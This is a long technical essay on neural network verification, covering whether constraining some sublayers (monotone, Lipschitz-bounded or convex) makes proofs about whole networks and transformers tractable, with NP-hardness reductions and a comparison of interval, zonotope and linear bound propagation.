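# Can constraining some components of a neural network make verification of the whole tractable?

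## What is being verified, and what does it mean to constrain a part?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing inputs one at a time cannot prove this. The proof methods come from the verification of ordinary programs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the style of argument to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved a small factorial program correct by breaking it into single instructions, proving a lemma about each and combining the lemmas. Network verification applies the same approach to layers instead of instructions.

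Training can turn a layer into almost any function of its kind, and the lemmas one can prove about that function are often too weak to help with the next layer. This is especially a problem for transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Some researchers therefore design layers so that strong lemmas hold from the start. For example, a layer can be built so that its output never falls when its input rises, never changes by more than a known multiple of the change in its input, or is a convex function of its input. Such restrictions limit what a layer can compute, so it matters whether constraining only some of the layers is enough to make a proof about the whole network feasible.

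### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set of inputs, and a property the output must have for every input in the set. Albarghouthi writes it as a precondition on the input, a call to the network, and a postcondition on the output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's yearly contest, adds a time limit and calls the result an instance.

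The usual case is a classifier. It computes a score for each class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose it puts an input x in class y. The proof must show that y stays ahead after any small change to x:

F_y(x′) − F_j(x′) > 0, for every other class j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The smallest of these differences is the margin. The norm determines which changes count as small. In the ∞-norm, each coordinate may move by up to ε independently of the rest, so the input set is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The 2-norm measures straight-line distance, and the 1-norm adds up the sizes of the changes. For a greyscale image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the ∞-norm with ε = 0.1 allows every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.1.

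A proof of this kind shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that is confidently wrong at x, and provably robust there, is wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The paper uses "certificate" to mean a radius ε within which the prediction provably cannot change. The word also refers to any other computed bound that provably holds across the whole input set.

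### Sound, complete and tractable

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it also proves every true property and produces a counterexample to every false one. Soundness is essential, and the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer but deducts 150 for an incorrect one. For networks built from the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, and known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

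Most work on large networks therefore gives up completeness and over-approximates. The method computes a set that contains every possible output, along with some that the network never produces. If the whole set has the required property, so do the real outputs. If part of it lacks the property, the real outputs may or may not have it. In Albarghouthi's two-class example, the second class always wins when the first score lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4. If the second range is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the two ranges overlap. Some input may flip the answer, or the overlap may be an artefact of the bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call the second possibility a false alarm in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

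Verification is therefore tractable only if a computer can find the bound in polynomial time and the bound is tight enough to prove something useful. For example, the bound that every class probability lies between 0 and 1 is sound and requires no computation, but it can't certify any prediction. Over-approximation, which gives less trivial bounds, also usually takes polynomial time, as Liu and colleagues note. The difficulty is making the bounds tight. Researchers usually measure tightness by searching for the largest ε at which a method still succeeds on a given network and input.

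The two transformers in this year's competition are small image classifiers, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced the standard normalization step with one that is easier to bound. The proofs cover perturbations of size ε = 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The models classify about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

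### A transformer block, step by step

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table assigns each token a vector of d numbers, its embedding. A text of n tokens thus becomes a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and a stack of blocks transforms this matrix without changing its shape. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) gives the form of the block in current language models:

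Z = X + Attn(Norm(X))

X′ = Z + FFN(Norm(Z))

Attn is the attention sublayer, FFN is a feed-forward network, and Norm is a normalization step. The terms "X +" and "Z +" are residual connections, which add a sublayer's input to its output. The original transformer normalized after this addition, but most models now normalize before the sublayer.

Normalization rescales each row separately. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) states the classic version, layer normalization, as

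LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + δ) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d entries of the row, δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, uses a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root of the mean square. Either way the divisor depends on the input, so the step is not linear. Verification papers often sidestep it. Liu and colleagues use models that leave out the variance, and the competition's batch normalization divides by a number that is fixed once training ends.

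Attention is the only place in the block where tokens exchange information. It multiplies its input, here again called X, by three learned matrices to obtain queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. For each pair of tokens i and j it then computes an attention score, the dot product of query i and key j, scaled down by the square root of the key length d_k:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k.

The softmax function turns the scores of token i into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

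a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).

The output for token i is the weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j of the value vectors. In matrix form,

Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

A real model runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs with another linear map. Unlike an ordinary layer, which multiplies its input by fixed weights, attention multiplies input-dependent quantities by one another. It does this twice, first multiplying queries by keys and then attention weights by values.

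The feed-forward network works on each row independently. In its classic form, with x as a column vector,

FFN(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

LLaMA and Qwen, another open family, use a gated form called SwiGLU instead:

FFN(x) = W_down((W_up x) ⊙ σ(W_gate x)), with σ(z) = z · sigmoid(z).

Here too one input-dependent quantity multiplies another.

### Three ways to constrain a sublayer

Constraining a sublayer means restricting its weights and activation functions so that it has a specified mathematical property whatever parameters training produces. This is stronger than encouraging the property with a penalty during training. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, observe that penalties usually act only on the training samples, so the property may fail on other inputs, which a proof must also cover.

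A function is monotone if raising any input coordinate never lowers any output coordinate. A linear layer Wx + b is monotone exactly when every entry of W is non-negative. ReLU and the sigmoid are non-decreasing, so a layer with non-negative weights and either activation is monotone. A network built from such layers is also monotone, because if x ≤ x′ in every coordinate, then g(x) ≤ g(x′), and hence f(g(x)) ≤ f(g(x′)). To keep the weights non-negative, the designer can train an unrestricted matrix and use the absolute values or squares of its entries in the network. However, a ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex as well as monotone, so it cannot represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues remove this limit by alternating activations that flatten out for large negative inputs with ones that flatten out for large positive inputs.

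A function is Lipschitz-bounded with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer in the 2-norm, this is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. ReLU has constant 1. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for limiting a layer's constant into three families. The first adds a penalty that pulls W towards an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. The penalty doesn't guarantee the limit, so a proof that relies on it must still bound the norm of the trained matrix. The second builds the limit into the layer, for instance by dividing W by an estimate of its spectral norm. The third changes the training algorithm so that W stays orthogonal throughout.

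Lipschitz constants multiply under composition, so if f has constant L and g has constant M, then f after g has a constant of at most LM. A chain of layers with constant 1 therefore has a bound of 1 at any length, while ten layers with constant 2 have a bound of 1,024. Residual connections raise the bound, because x + f(x) can have a constant as large as 1 + L. They preserve monotonicity, however, because the sum of two monotone functions is monotone.

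A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, build this into a network whose layers compute

z_(i+1) = g_i(W_i z_i + U_i x + b_i),

where z_i is the output of the previous layer, x is the original input and g_i is the activation function. The first layer sees only x. The output is convex in x provided that all the W_i are non-negative and every g_i is convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. The matrices U_i, which carry the input directly to each layer, may have entries of either sign, and so may the biases b_i. The proof goes layer by layer. A non-negative weighted sum of convex functions is convex, adding a linear function of x does not disturb that, and a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function is convex again. In training, one can set negative entries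 of W_i to zero after every step or write the entries as squares or exponentials, two options that *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes.

Convexity is harder to preserve under composition than the other two properties, because the outer function has to be non-decreasing as well as convex. For example, g(x) = x² − 1 and f(u) = u² are both convex, but f(g(x)) = (x² − 1)² has two separate minima with a hump between them. An input-convex network may have negative weights on its input, so feeding one such network into another is not guaranteed to give a convex function unless the second network's input weights are non-negative.

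To make a current feed-forward sublayer satisfy either sign-based constraint, monotonicity or convexity, a designer has to change the activation and remove the gate as well as change the signs of some weights. The activation inside SwiGLU, z · sigmoid(z), is neither monotone nor convex, because as z decreases from zero it falls below zero and then rises back towards it. The multiplication that follows preserves neither property.

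### Which inputs the proofs cover

With images, a box around the input is a reasonable set to verify over, since every point in it is more or less an image. The choice of set is much less obvious for text, which is discrete.

The most common approach is to perturb embeddings. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first robustness verification algorithm for transformers, and much later work uses the same kind of problem, in which some rows of X may each move by up to ε. Liu and colleagues perturb one word at a time in sentiment classifiers of one to six layers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, perturb all tokens together, with ε between 0.001 and 0.002, which they report is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap. The set of inputs covered by such a proof therefore contains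 no actual sentence except the original. The proof still gives some information about the network's sensitivity, but it doesn't cover what happens when a user changes a word.

Word substitutions come closer to that. Someone lists the permitted synonyms for each word, and the proof must cover every combination. Ten words with five options each give almost ten million sentences, so Albarghouthi encloses them in a box that runs, in each coordinate, from the smallest to the largest value among the synonyms. The box is easy to build, but most points in it correspond to no sentence, and the network has to behave well on those too.

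The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes a related approach, starting from whole sentences. A language model converts each sentence and a collection of its rewordings into vectors of 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing those vectors becomes the input set. The proof covers only a small classifier with 128 hidden units that takes the vectors as input, not the language model that produced them.

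Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are meant to represent the embedding gap. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Shrinking an ε-ball makes it easier to verify but less likely to contain any sentence the network has not seen. In their experiments, boxes built from rewordings were easier to verify than ε-balls and more likely to contain unseen sentences. But a rewording can change the meaning of the original. Asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as a question about the chatbot's identity.

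None of these sets covers arbitrary prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of length twenty, and most are not close to any reference sentence. A sound bound over a box around the embeddings of the entire vocabulary at each position would cover them all. But a useful model gives different answers to different prompts, so "the answer stays the same" is false on that set, however tight the bound. The proof would need a different property that should hold whatever the user types, and someone would have to write it as a condition on the network's output. Albarghouthi and others in the field consider that step harder than the verification itself.

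## Can constraining some parts be enough in the worst case?

Constraining some of a network's parts does not, in general, make it tractable to decide whether the network satisfies a specified property. Unless P = NP, no complete method can settle every instance in polynomial time, and a single unconstrained linear map is enough to make the problem this hard. This follows from a theorem about ordinary ReLU networks, and a short construction extends the result to transformers.

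### Why exact ReLU verification is hard

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. In verification, the NP-complete question is whether some input in the set violates the property, so proving the property means showing that the answer is no.

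Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued for NP-completeness by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not B" as 1 − b, and each clause as

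1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every one.

However, an input set such as a box also contains fractions. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit for each input that was supposed to reject values far from 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this circuit accepts every value between 0 and 1, and repaired the proof with the function |x − ½|. Two ReLUs can compute it, as ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), and on the interval from 0 to 1 it reaches its largest value only at the two ends. One hidden layer is then enough for the whole reduction:

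f(x) = Σ_i |x_i − ½| − Σ_c ReLU(1 − q_c1 − q_c2 − q_c3),

where i runs over the variables and c over the clauses. With n variables, the first sum is at most n/2, and the second is never negative. The output therefore reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "f(x) stays below n/2 on the box" holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed a violating input as the evidence, without showing that one with a reasonable number of digits always exists. The corrected proof uses a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning they pass their input through instead of returning zero. Given this list, the remaining conditions are all linear, so a computer can find a suitable input in polynomial time.

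The hardness does not depend on unusual weights. Sälzer and Lange proved that it persists even when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that it also survives small random noise, so it does not rely on exact coincidences between weights. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose maximum over the input box is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It is known to be NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so the gap grows with m. Adding noise with a standard deviation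 of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias changes the correct answer to the verification problem with probability at most e^(−m/8).

If a complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on all such noisy networks, every problem in NP would therefore have an efficient randomized algorithm, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. However, the theorem concerns networks that an adversary chose before the noise was added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

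### The role of the free linear maps

ReLU is monotone and convex, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Every nonlinear part of an ordinary ReLU network therefore satisfies all three constraints, yet exact verification is still NP-hard. The only unconstrained parts are the linear maps between the ReLUs, whose weights can be positive or negative. If all those weights were non-negative, the whole network would be monotone, and its maximum over a box of inputs would be its value at the corner where every input is largest.

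Soltanalian describes a network in which only one of these maps needs negative weights. Take a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges connecting some of them, and assign each vertex i an input x_i between 0 and 1. The network computes

Σ |x_i − x_j| = Σ [ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)],

with one term for each edge. The first linear map takes the differences and has weights of both signs. Everything after it is monotone. The sum is convex in each coordinate, so moving a coordinate to one of its two ends, with the others held still, can always be done without lowering the output. Some maximum therefore has only zeros and ones as inputs. Such an input splits the vertices into two groups, and the output counts the edges that run between the groups. Finding the largest possible count is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The network as a whole is convex, so convexity does not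 make its maximum easy to find either.

A matrix norm expresses the same difficulty without the graph. For a matrix Q, define

‖Q‖∞→1 = max uᵀQv, over all vectors u and v with entries 1 and −1.

For any given v, the best u matches the signs of the entries of Qv. The norm is therefore the largest value of Σ_i |(Qv)_i| when each coordinate of v ranges from −1 to 1, which is the maximum of a ReLU network over a box. Suppose Q has one row per edge, with 1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other and zeros elsewhere. Each edge between the two groups contributes 2, so ‖Q‖∞→1 is twice the maximum cut. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the norm is 4. Computing this norm is therefore NP-hard in general. uᵀQv also resembles an attention score, in which one input-dependent vector multiplies another, and exact bounds on a single attention head are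 hard to compute for a related reason.

Also limiting the Lipschitz constants of the linear maps does not remove the hardness. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, we can divide each layer's weights by a large enough number, and adjust the biases to match, so that no layer has a constant above 1. The output shrinks by a known factor. If we shrink the property's threshold by the same factor, the answer to the exact question doesn't change. A Lipschitz limit can make a proof easy when the output is far from the threshold, but in the rescaled hard instances the distance is tiny.

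### The same construction in a transformer

A transformer with unconstrained attention can imitate any ReLU network even if all its feed-forward sublayers are monotone. The argument below is derived from the definition of the transformer block, not taken from the literature, and initially ignores normalization.

Consider a text of one token, whose vector is x. Softmax has only one score to work with, so it returns a weight of 1 whatever the query and key are. The attention sublayer multiplies x by the value matrix W_V and then by an output matrix W_O, which combines the heads. Together with the residual connection, the result is

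x + xW_V W_O = x(I + W_V W_O).

If the heads together are at least as wide as the embedding, as they usually are, the product W_V W_O can be any d × d matrix, so the attention sublayer can be any linear map. A coordinate that always holds the value 1 supplies the biases.

The feed-forward sublayer provides the ReLUs. Suppose that the ReLU network to be imitated has reached a layer with inputs a and pre-activations h = Wa + b, the values to which it is about to apply ReLU. The transformer keeps a set of spare coordinates next to the ones it is using, and a block works as follows:

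(h, 0) → (h, ReLU(h)) → (h′, 0).

The attention sublayer writes h and sets the spare coordinates to zero. The feed-forward sublayer then reads h and adds ReLU(h) to the spare coordinates, which keep the residual connection from mixing ReLU(h) with h. The next block's attention sublayer reads ReLU(h), computes the next layer's pre-activations h′, and clears the spare coordinates again. The feed-forward weights are all 0 or 1, so the feed-forward sublayer is monotone. Each output is also a convex function of the input, and the sublayer's Lipschitz constant is 1 in the usual norms.

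The transformer needs one block per hidden layer and roughly twice the width of the original network, so the translation takes polynomial time. Exact verification of transformers with monotone feed-forward sublayers and unconstrained attention is therefore NP-hard. The maximum cut network needs only one block, followed by an output layer that adds up the spare coordinates.

The one-token case arises in most language models, because a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token of any text always gives itself a weight of 1. The construction also works with the simplified normalization that subtracts the mean without dividing, as in the transformers that Liu and colleagues verified. Storing −h next to h, and −1 next to 1, keeps the mean at zero when the feed-forward sublayer receives its input. The mean is no longer zero once ReLU(h) is stored, but the next attention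 sublayer can undo the shift with a linear map. The construction does not cover full normalization, whose divisor depends on the input.

### What a constraint can still improve

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Much depends on how many ReLUs have inputs whose sign is undecided. A ReLU whose input is provably positive over the whole set returns that input unchanged, and one whose input is provably negative returns zero. Both act as linear functions, so only the remaining ReLUs require a choice between the positive and negative cases.

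With k undecided ReLUs, there are at most 2^k combinations of signs. The network is linear within each combination, so a linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, can find the worst input in polynomial time. Ten undecided ReLUs require at most 1,024 linear programs. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their solver, Reluplex, proved several properties of these networks because it splits a ReLU into two cases only when other steps fail to settle it.

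Having few inputs also limits how many sign patterns can occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU's input changes sign along a line in the plane. A thousand ReLUs therefore divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions, each with its own sign pattern, although 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns are conceivable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all such regions for deeper networks. For d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. Because d is in the exponent, the algorithm is of little use for transformers, whose embeddings often have thousands of coordinates.

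Constraining one sublayer can help by lowering k. Suppose a ReLU's input is bounded between −0.3 and 0.8. If constraining an earlier sublayer narrows those bounds to 0.1 and 0.5, that ReLU needs no split, and the maximum number of cases halves. Smaller sets also help when the free part is attention, which has no ReLU signs to count, because each score and weight can then vary less.

The constraint can also be useful if it leaves a remainder that has an exact bound. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, recall the simplest case, a linear classifier with scores w_iᵀx + b_i. If x may move by up to ε in the 2-norm from a point x⁰, the greatest lead that class j can gain over class i is

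(w_j − w_i)ᵀx⁰ + b_j − b_i + ε‖w_j − w_i‖₂.

If the only free part of a network is a linear classifier at the end, and the outputs of the constrained part before it fill exactly a ball of known radius, this formula determines whether the property holds without any search. If the ball only encloses those outputs, the formula gives a sound bound but may indicate a violation that can't occur.

One can also give up exactness, as most methods for large networks do. Dvijotham and colleagues write verification as a search for the largest violation of the property, so an upper bound below zero proves that the property holds. Their method attaches a numerical penalty to each equation linking one layer to the next, so the layers can be optimized separately. Every choice of penalties gives a valid bound, and finding the best choice is a convex problem, but even the best bound may be loose. Froese and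 colleagues prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee tight bounds for all networks unless P = NP. An efficient method with such a guarantee would have to use something specific about the network, which a well-chosen constraint could supply.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how fast the running time must grow. To prove more precise lower bounds, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under this assumption, Froese and colleagues showed that the exponent in the running time of any exact algorithm for ReLU verification must grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. For a fixed number of layers, listing the regions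 would then be essentially optimal.

The proof starts from a graph whose vertices have k colours. The task is to find a clique, a set of vertices all connected to one another, with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex has a whole-number code. The output has narrow peaks where an input equals the code of a vertex of its colour, and further peaks where two inputs add up to the sum of the codes of two connected vertices. No two pairs of codes have the same sum. All the peaks coincide exactly when the graph contains the required clique. Since the network has only k inputs, a lower bound in terms of the size of the clique becomes one in terms of d.

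In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with an AI-generated algorithm and a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new running time for 3-SAT is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)), times a polynomial. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found.

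Froese and colleagues derived their lower bounds from the lower bound for cliques, which relied on the hypothesis, so their bounds are no longer supported. They may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The new algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating the arithmetic of a neural network would probably add too many as well.

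ReLU verification is still NP-complete, since the proof never used the Exponential Time Hypothesis. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, when Fortnow returned to the subject in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity). Froese and colleagues' reduction from cliques also remains valid. It rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the network's size with an exponent independent of d, provided that no algorithm for finding cliques of size k has an exponent independent of k. That condition used to follow from the hypothesis but is now a separate conjecture. The algorithms that go through 2^k cases or n^((ℓ−1)d) regions don't depend on any conjecture.

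The refutation does not change the speed of today's verifiers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the stated running time does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat the method behind practical SAT solvers, which learns a new clause from each failed attempt.

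## How do interval, zonotope and linear bounds lose precision?

Incomplete verifiers usually work by bound propagation. They start with the set of allowed inputs, enclose the first layer's possible outputs in a simple shape, pass that shape to the next layer, and repeat until they reach the network's output. The common shapes are boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds. Propagating any of them takes polynomial time, so the important question is how much precision each loses. Networks with two inputs are large enough to show where the losses occur.

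### Boxes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, or equivalently a centre c and a radius δ. An affine layer Wx + b moves the centre to Wc + b. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the inputs, and it moves furthest when every input moves in the direction that helps. The new radius is therefore

δ′ = |W|δ,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU is non-decreasing, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output. IBP computes two numbers per neuron where an ordinary run computes one. Its cost is thus of the same order as running the network once, as *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) notes.

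For any single layer this gives the smallest possible box, and the loss appears only when layers follow one another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network without any ReLUs computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = h₁ + h₂.

Since y = 2x₁, the true range is −2 to 2. IBP correctly bounds h₁ and h₂ between −2 and 2, then adds the ranges to get −4 to 4. But an output of 4 would need both h₁ = 2, which requires x₂ = 1, and h₂ = 2, which requires x₂ = −1. The box contains the impossible point (2, 2) because it stores a separate range for each coordinate and doesn't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs.

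### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps that record. It describes a set of vectors as

c + Ge, with every entry of e between −1 and 1.

The entries of e are noise terms that all coordinates share, and the matrix G has one row per coordinate and one column per noise term. Coordinate i ranges from c_i − Σ_j |G_ij| to c_i + Σ_j |G_ij|. An affine layer maps c to Wc + b and G to WG exactly. In the example, h₁ = e₁ + e₂ and h₂ = e₁ − e₂, so e₂ cancels in the sum and y = 2e₁, which ranges from −2 to 2.

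The loss comes from ReLU. The zonotope stays exact unless a ReLU is undecided, with limits l < 0 < u on its input z. The graph then has a bend, which a zonotope cannot represent. The verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and writes

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

The new noise term covers the distance between the lines. The true error is a fixed function of z, but the zonotope treats it as independent of everything else.

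Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same two maps with ReLUs in between and inputs from 0 to 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true range is 0 to 2. The first ReLU is decided because its input is never negative. The second ReLU's input has limits −1 and 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼, and the zonotope gives a range of 0 to 2.5. IBP gives 0 to 3. The paper's calculation uses a noise term twice as large as necessary, which is sound but widens the zonotope's range to 0 to 3, the same as IBP's.

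Zonotopes can give looser bounds than boxes. For one ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, the lower of the zonotope's two parallel lines reaches −½, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. IBP gives the correct lower limit of 0.

Zonotopes also take more computation than IBP. Multiplying W by G takes as much computation as running the layer once for each noise term, and every undecided ReLU adds a noise term. For m layers of n neurons, with about n inputs and most ReLUs undecided, the total is on the order of m²n³ steps. IBP takes on the order of mn² steps, which is about 10,000 times fewer for ten layers of 1,000 neurons.

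### Linear bounds

Linear bounds enclose each undecided ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

CROWN and DeepPoly take this approach, and Baader, Müller and colleagues describe them as mathematically identical in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). Both typically set α to 0 or 1 depending on l and u. Fixing α at u/(u − l) instead makes the lines parallel and gives the zonotope bound. The CROWN paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), reports that choosing the lower line for each neuron certifies larger radii than Fast-Lin, an earlier method with parallel lines. It also gives bounding lines for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan. Softmax and dot products need their own bounding functions.

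To bound an output, the verifier works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. It then substitutes the affine map that produced the ReLUs' inputs, which is an exact step, and repeats the procedure until only the network's input remains. In the example with ReLUs,

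y ≤ h₁ + ½h₂ + ½ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which is at most 2.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The verifier uses the input box only in the last step, after terms of opposite sign have cancelled. Without ReLUs, the bound is exact for the same reason.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs limits for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a current implementation that finds these limits by first running IBP on the whole network. Then, for each layer that still has undecided ReLUs, it runs a separate backward pass from that layer to the input. There can be as many passes as layers, and each one multiplies n × n matrices up to m times, so the full method takes O(m²n³) steps, as *Certified but Private* (2026) calculates. This is the same order as for zonotopes.

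A variant called CROWN-IBP keeps the IBP bounds for the hidden neurons and runs only the final backward pass, which takes less computation but is less precise. Linear bounds can also be carried forwards from the input. The number of steps then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically, but *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) shows that these bounds are looser than CROWN's.

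### When layer-by-layer boxes are exact

The first example lost a factor of two without any ReLU. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse this kind of loss in deep linear networks, which consist only of matrices W₁, …, W_L applied in turn. For an input box of radius ε, the smallest box around the outputs has radius

|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε,

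while IBP gives

|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε.

Contributions of opposite sign can cancel in the first formula, which multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, but not in the second, which takes absolute values first. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the first radius to the second the tightness. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when the IBP box is far too wide. In the example, the product of the two matrices is (2, 0) and the product of their absolute values is (2, 2), so the radii are 2 and 4 and the tightness is ½.

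For two layers, IBP is exact on every input box if and only if, for each input j and output i, the products

(W₂)_ik (W₁)_kj

are either all non-negative or all non-positive as k runs over the hidden neurons. In other words, all paths from an input to an output must push the output in the same direction. In the example, the two paths from x₁ have weights 1 and 1, but the paths from x₂ have weights 1 and −1. Networks with non-negative weights always meet the condition.

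The condition also allows negative weights, but it leaves little freedom in choosing signs. Suppose the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights. The sign of entry (i, j) of W₂W₁ is then the sign of (W₂)_ik times the sign of (W₁)_kj, for any hidden neuron k, so the signs in one row and one column of the product determine all the others. A designer can therefore choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100. Reversing the signs of suitable inputs and outputs also makes every entry of the product positive, so a network of this kind that IBP bounds exactly is a monotone function with some of its inputs and outputs negated.

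Networks with random initial weights are far from meeting the condition. For two layers with independent Gaussian weights and d₁ hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio of the expected radii as

τ(d₁) = √π Γ((d₁ + 1)/2) / (d₁ Γ(d₁/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d₁ this is about √(π/(2d₁)). The reason is that d₁ terms with random signs add up to something of order √d₁, whereas their absolute values add up to something of order d₁. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide.

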